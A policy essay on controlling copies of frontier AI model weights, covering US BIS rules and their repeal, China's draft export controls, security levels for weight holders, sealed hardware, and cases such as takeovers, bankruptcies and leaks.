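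BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's ability, partly because developers decide how much to use before training starts. A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after two years developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25, far below the threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

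The entry did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold in January 2025, and judged that the benefits of publication, including for small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks for the time being. Someone who downloaded an open model could also train it further, using up to 25 percent of the original computation or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher, without the model becoming controlled.

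BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, since a hostile buyer would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download. The control would therefore have lapsed for each closed model once an open one overtook it. This is a sensible feature for any approved-customer list because it removes outdated restrictions without an official having to act.

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send covered weights to any country, but companies based in 19 favoured places could receive them without one, even at a site in most other countries, if the site met security conditions. This exception depended on a company's nationality and the site's security, so no committee had to vet each company by name. BIS's explanation describes a presumption of denial for every licence application, but the regulation itself, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule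 (US BIS)*, applies that presumption only to recipients with a head office or ultimate parent outside the 19 places.

BIS also claimed authority over some models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. It did not restrict API access.

The department never enforced any of this, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed 4E091 from the control list, as Morrison Foerster notes. That was the department's only specific control on model weights, even though nobody can cut off a customer's access to a copy it already holds. In June, Commerce had restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models through an API, which a provider can cut off. One explanation is that leading developers already have strong commercial reasons not to hand out their weights, so officials may have seen less need for a rule.

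If officials change their minds, they could send another is-informed letter. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a more general approach, using a holding category on the control list and publishing the technical features that worry the government. Developers could then tell in advance whether a model was likely to qualify.

### China's draft controls

China is moving towards controls on copies of model weights as the United States drops its own. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

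The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report how it would apply:

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Installs it on a foreign customer's computers | Needs an export licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
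| Publishes the weights | Can get an automatic licence |
| Offers it abroad through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| Provides a lightweight version for users' own devices | Not covered |

The automatic licences are supposed to be approved almost as soon as the company files. Models that are already public are exempt. A few technologies would be banned from export altogether, such as AI that generates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

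A model's parameter count is easier to check than the number of operations used to train it, because anyone with the weights file can count the parameters. But it is an even rougher guide to what the model can do. A well-trained model with 1.9 trillion parameters could easily be more dangerous than a poorly trained one with 2.1 trillion.

Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before sending any listed technology abroad. They must name the recipient and the country and describe the intended use, according to MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). An account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

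### Who else holds closed weights

Organisations other than the developer can also hold copies of a model's weights. Amazon keeps the weights of Anthropic's models in its own data centres and sells access to the models. Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Google offers its Gemini models on machines in the customer's own building, with no internet connection if the customer prefers. Press accounts of the June 2026 lists describe access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but don't mention copies of either model.

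How well should such a holder protect the file? Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, proposed five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), according to the kind of attacker each should probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
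| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought in 2024 that security level 5 was years away and would need help from governments. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, but did not claim that the measures would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems.

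BIS's Diffusion Rule would have required holders to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, log usage, vet staff and run a programme to detect disloyal insiders. They would also have had to limit how quickly data could leave through every interface connected to the weights. Any interface fast enough for someone to extract the whole file within six months would have had to be a narrow, thoroughly reviewed API. For the two-terabyte model, the threshold would have been about 127 kilobytes per second, or some 32,000 tokens of text per second.

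A cloud company can do all this, but a hospital probably can't and would be better off with an API account. Each extra holder also gives attackers another target. If 20 holders face independent risks, keeping the chance of any leak below 5 percent over three years means that each can have only about a one in 1,200 chance of losing the weights in any year. A list of approved holders should therefore be much shorter than a list of approved API customers, and applicants should have to explain why an API account wouldn't be enough.

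### Sealed hardware

A developer can put a model in a customer's building without giving the customer a readable copy, using a technique usually called confidential computing. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them. The customer's machine then uses a secret key built into its hardware to sign a report of which software it is running. If the developer's server accepts the report, it sends the decryption key, and the machine decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that its own administrators can't read.

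Encrypting the weights so that only approved software can decrypt them would stop a technician from copying a usable file to a portable drive, and a thief who stole the drives would get only encrypted data. It can also restore some of the control a developer has with an API. If the key has to be renewed every 30 days, the developer can end access by refusing to renew it, and the approved software can include classifiers that the customer can't remove.

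In 2025 university researchers used cheap equipment to defeat the hardware protection in current server processors from Intel and AMD, and showed that this also undermined the checks on Nvidia's chips. The attacks required physical access to the machine, and chipmakers generally say their designs don't aim to stop such attacks. That is reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre that holds strangers' data, but it is a serious gap when the machine belongs to the customer the developer is worried about. Some tamper detection and unannounced inspections would help, but they would need funding.

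Sealed hardware also doesn't control what an authorised user asks or does with the answers, so distillation remains possible. The customers with the best reasons to want their own copy may also refuse the arrangement. A weapons laboratory keeps its machines offline so that nothing outside can affect them, and it would not want a model that stops working when an outside company fails to renew a key. Officials could let such a site hold long-lasting keys, but they would then lose most of their ability to cut the site off.

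### A takeover

A Danish power company runs a model on its own servers because it doesn't want to send its control system code to anyone. A group from Abu Dhabi then buys the company. The weights stay on the same servers and the same engineers keep using the model, but the new owner can now tell them what to do with it.

The Diffusion Rule would have dealt with this badly. Its wording allowed companies with a head office *or* an ultimate parent in a favoured country to receive weights without a licence, so the Danish company would have kept its status. BIS's explanation was stricter and would have excluded the company because of its new parent. On either reading, the exception covered sending weights and did not require the company to delete a copy it had received before the sale.

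Under China's temporary rule, if a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a listed technology in China, that counts as an export and must be registered, even if no data crosses the border. An approval for weights could similarly treat a takeover as a transfer that needs permission in advance. The Chinese rule would not cover a copy already in Denmark, because it applies to technology inside China.

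Notice before the sale matters more here than with an API, because an API provider can suspend the account on the day of the sale. The developer could replace the power company's copy with API access or let the key expire while officials review the buyer. It would still have to trust that nobody had made an unprotected copy during the months of negotiation.

### A bankruptcy

If a small security firm that holds model weights runs out of money, an administrator takes over and has to raise as much as possible for the creditors. The servers are among the firm's most valuable property. The people who knew which drives held the weights may have left, and nobody is keen to pay for guards or the annual security assessment.

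A customer that becomes insolvent probably only had a licence to use the model, so its administrator shouldn't be able to sell the weights. But the developer may not be able to end the contract immediately, and the weights stay on the customer's drives while lawyers argue about it. US bankruptcy law often overrides clauses that cancel a contract because of insolvency, although there are exceptions for some intellectual property licences.

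BIS saw part of the problem when it listed a data centre's financial viability among the things to assess and required procedures for wiping and disposing of chips. For weights, the developer could ask for a deposit to cover supervised destruction of the drives, and officials could require the firm to name a custodian whose fees would come from the deposit. Expiring keys would help most, because the administrator could then sell the servers without selling a usable model, unless someone had already bypassed the protection.

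### Duties after delivery

Both cases end with a request that the customer delete its copy and confirm the deletion. An inspector can watch someone wipe a drive but can't establish that no other copy exists. A signed confirmation is still useful because the signer has to explain if the model turns up elsewhere, and a lie is easier to punish.

If weights leak, investigators need to know whose copy it was. A developer could make small, harmless changes to each holder's weights so that a leaked file can be traced to its holder. Further training might blur these marks, and two holders might find them by comparing files, but investigators would still catch a careless leaker. Holders can also be required to log who had access. BIS wanted records kept for five years.

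Fines and prosecution work only on someone the authorities can collect from or arrest. A bankrupt firm can't pay a fine, which is a reason to take a deposit in advance and make named managers responsible. The developer can also refuse to supply the next model. This is a considerable threat to a company that depends on having the latest version, since its old copy will be second-rate within a year or so, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service that wanted only one good copy.

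### The open-weight objection

Critics can argue that this effort is pointless because anyone will soon be able to download an equally good model. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and as of December 2026 they are some months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed closed ones by about three months on average, on a combined measure of many tests. That estimate is over a year old, and the gap may differ for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws.

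BIS accepted much of the argument when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. But it thought a delay was still worthwhile, because it would allow time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the weights spread. The chip limits for foreign data centres were meant to keep those centres about 12 months, or one generation, behind.

The value of delaying attackers' access to a model depends on how much defenders repair in the meantime. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and companies with early access repair half of those remaining every two months. If attackers get an equivalent open model after three months, about 350 flaws are left for them to find. After six months there are 125, and after a year about 16. If the government approves so few defenders that repairs take three times as long, 500 flaws remain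 after six months. A list that excludes the people who maintain the software can therefore waste much of the time it gains.

China's draft might lengthen the delay for hacking. It would ban exports of AI for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted searches for flaws. But open releases can get automatic licences, and it isn't clear how officials would treat a general model that is good at both. The ministry also promises to drop outdated technologies from the list (ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)), so the restrictions may not last.

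The case for delay is weaker when defenders need years to prepare. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, three extra months would do little for a country that needs new vaccines and factories to produce them. Guarding the closed weights would then make a lasting difference only if open developers also withheld such models or removed the dangerous knowledge before publishing.
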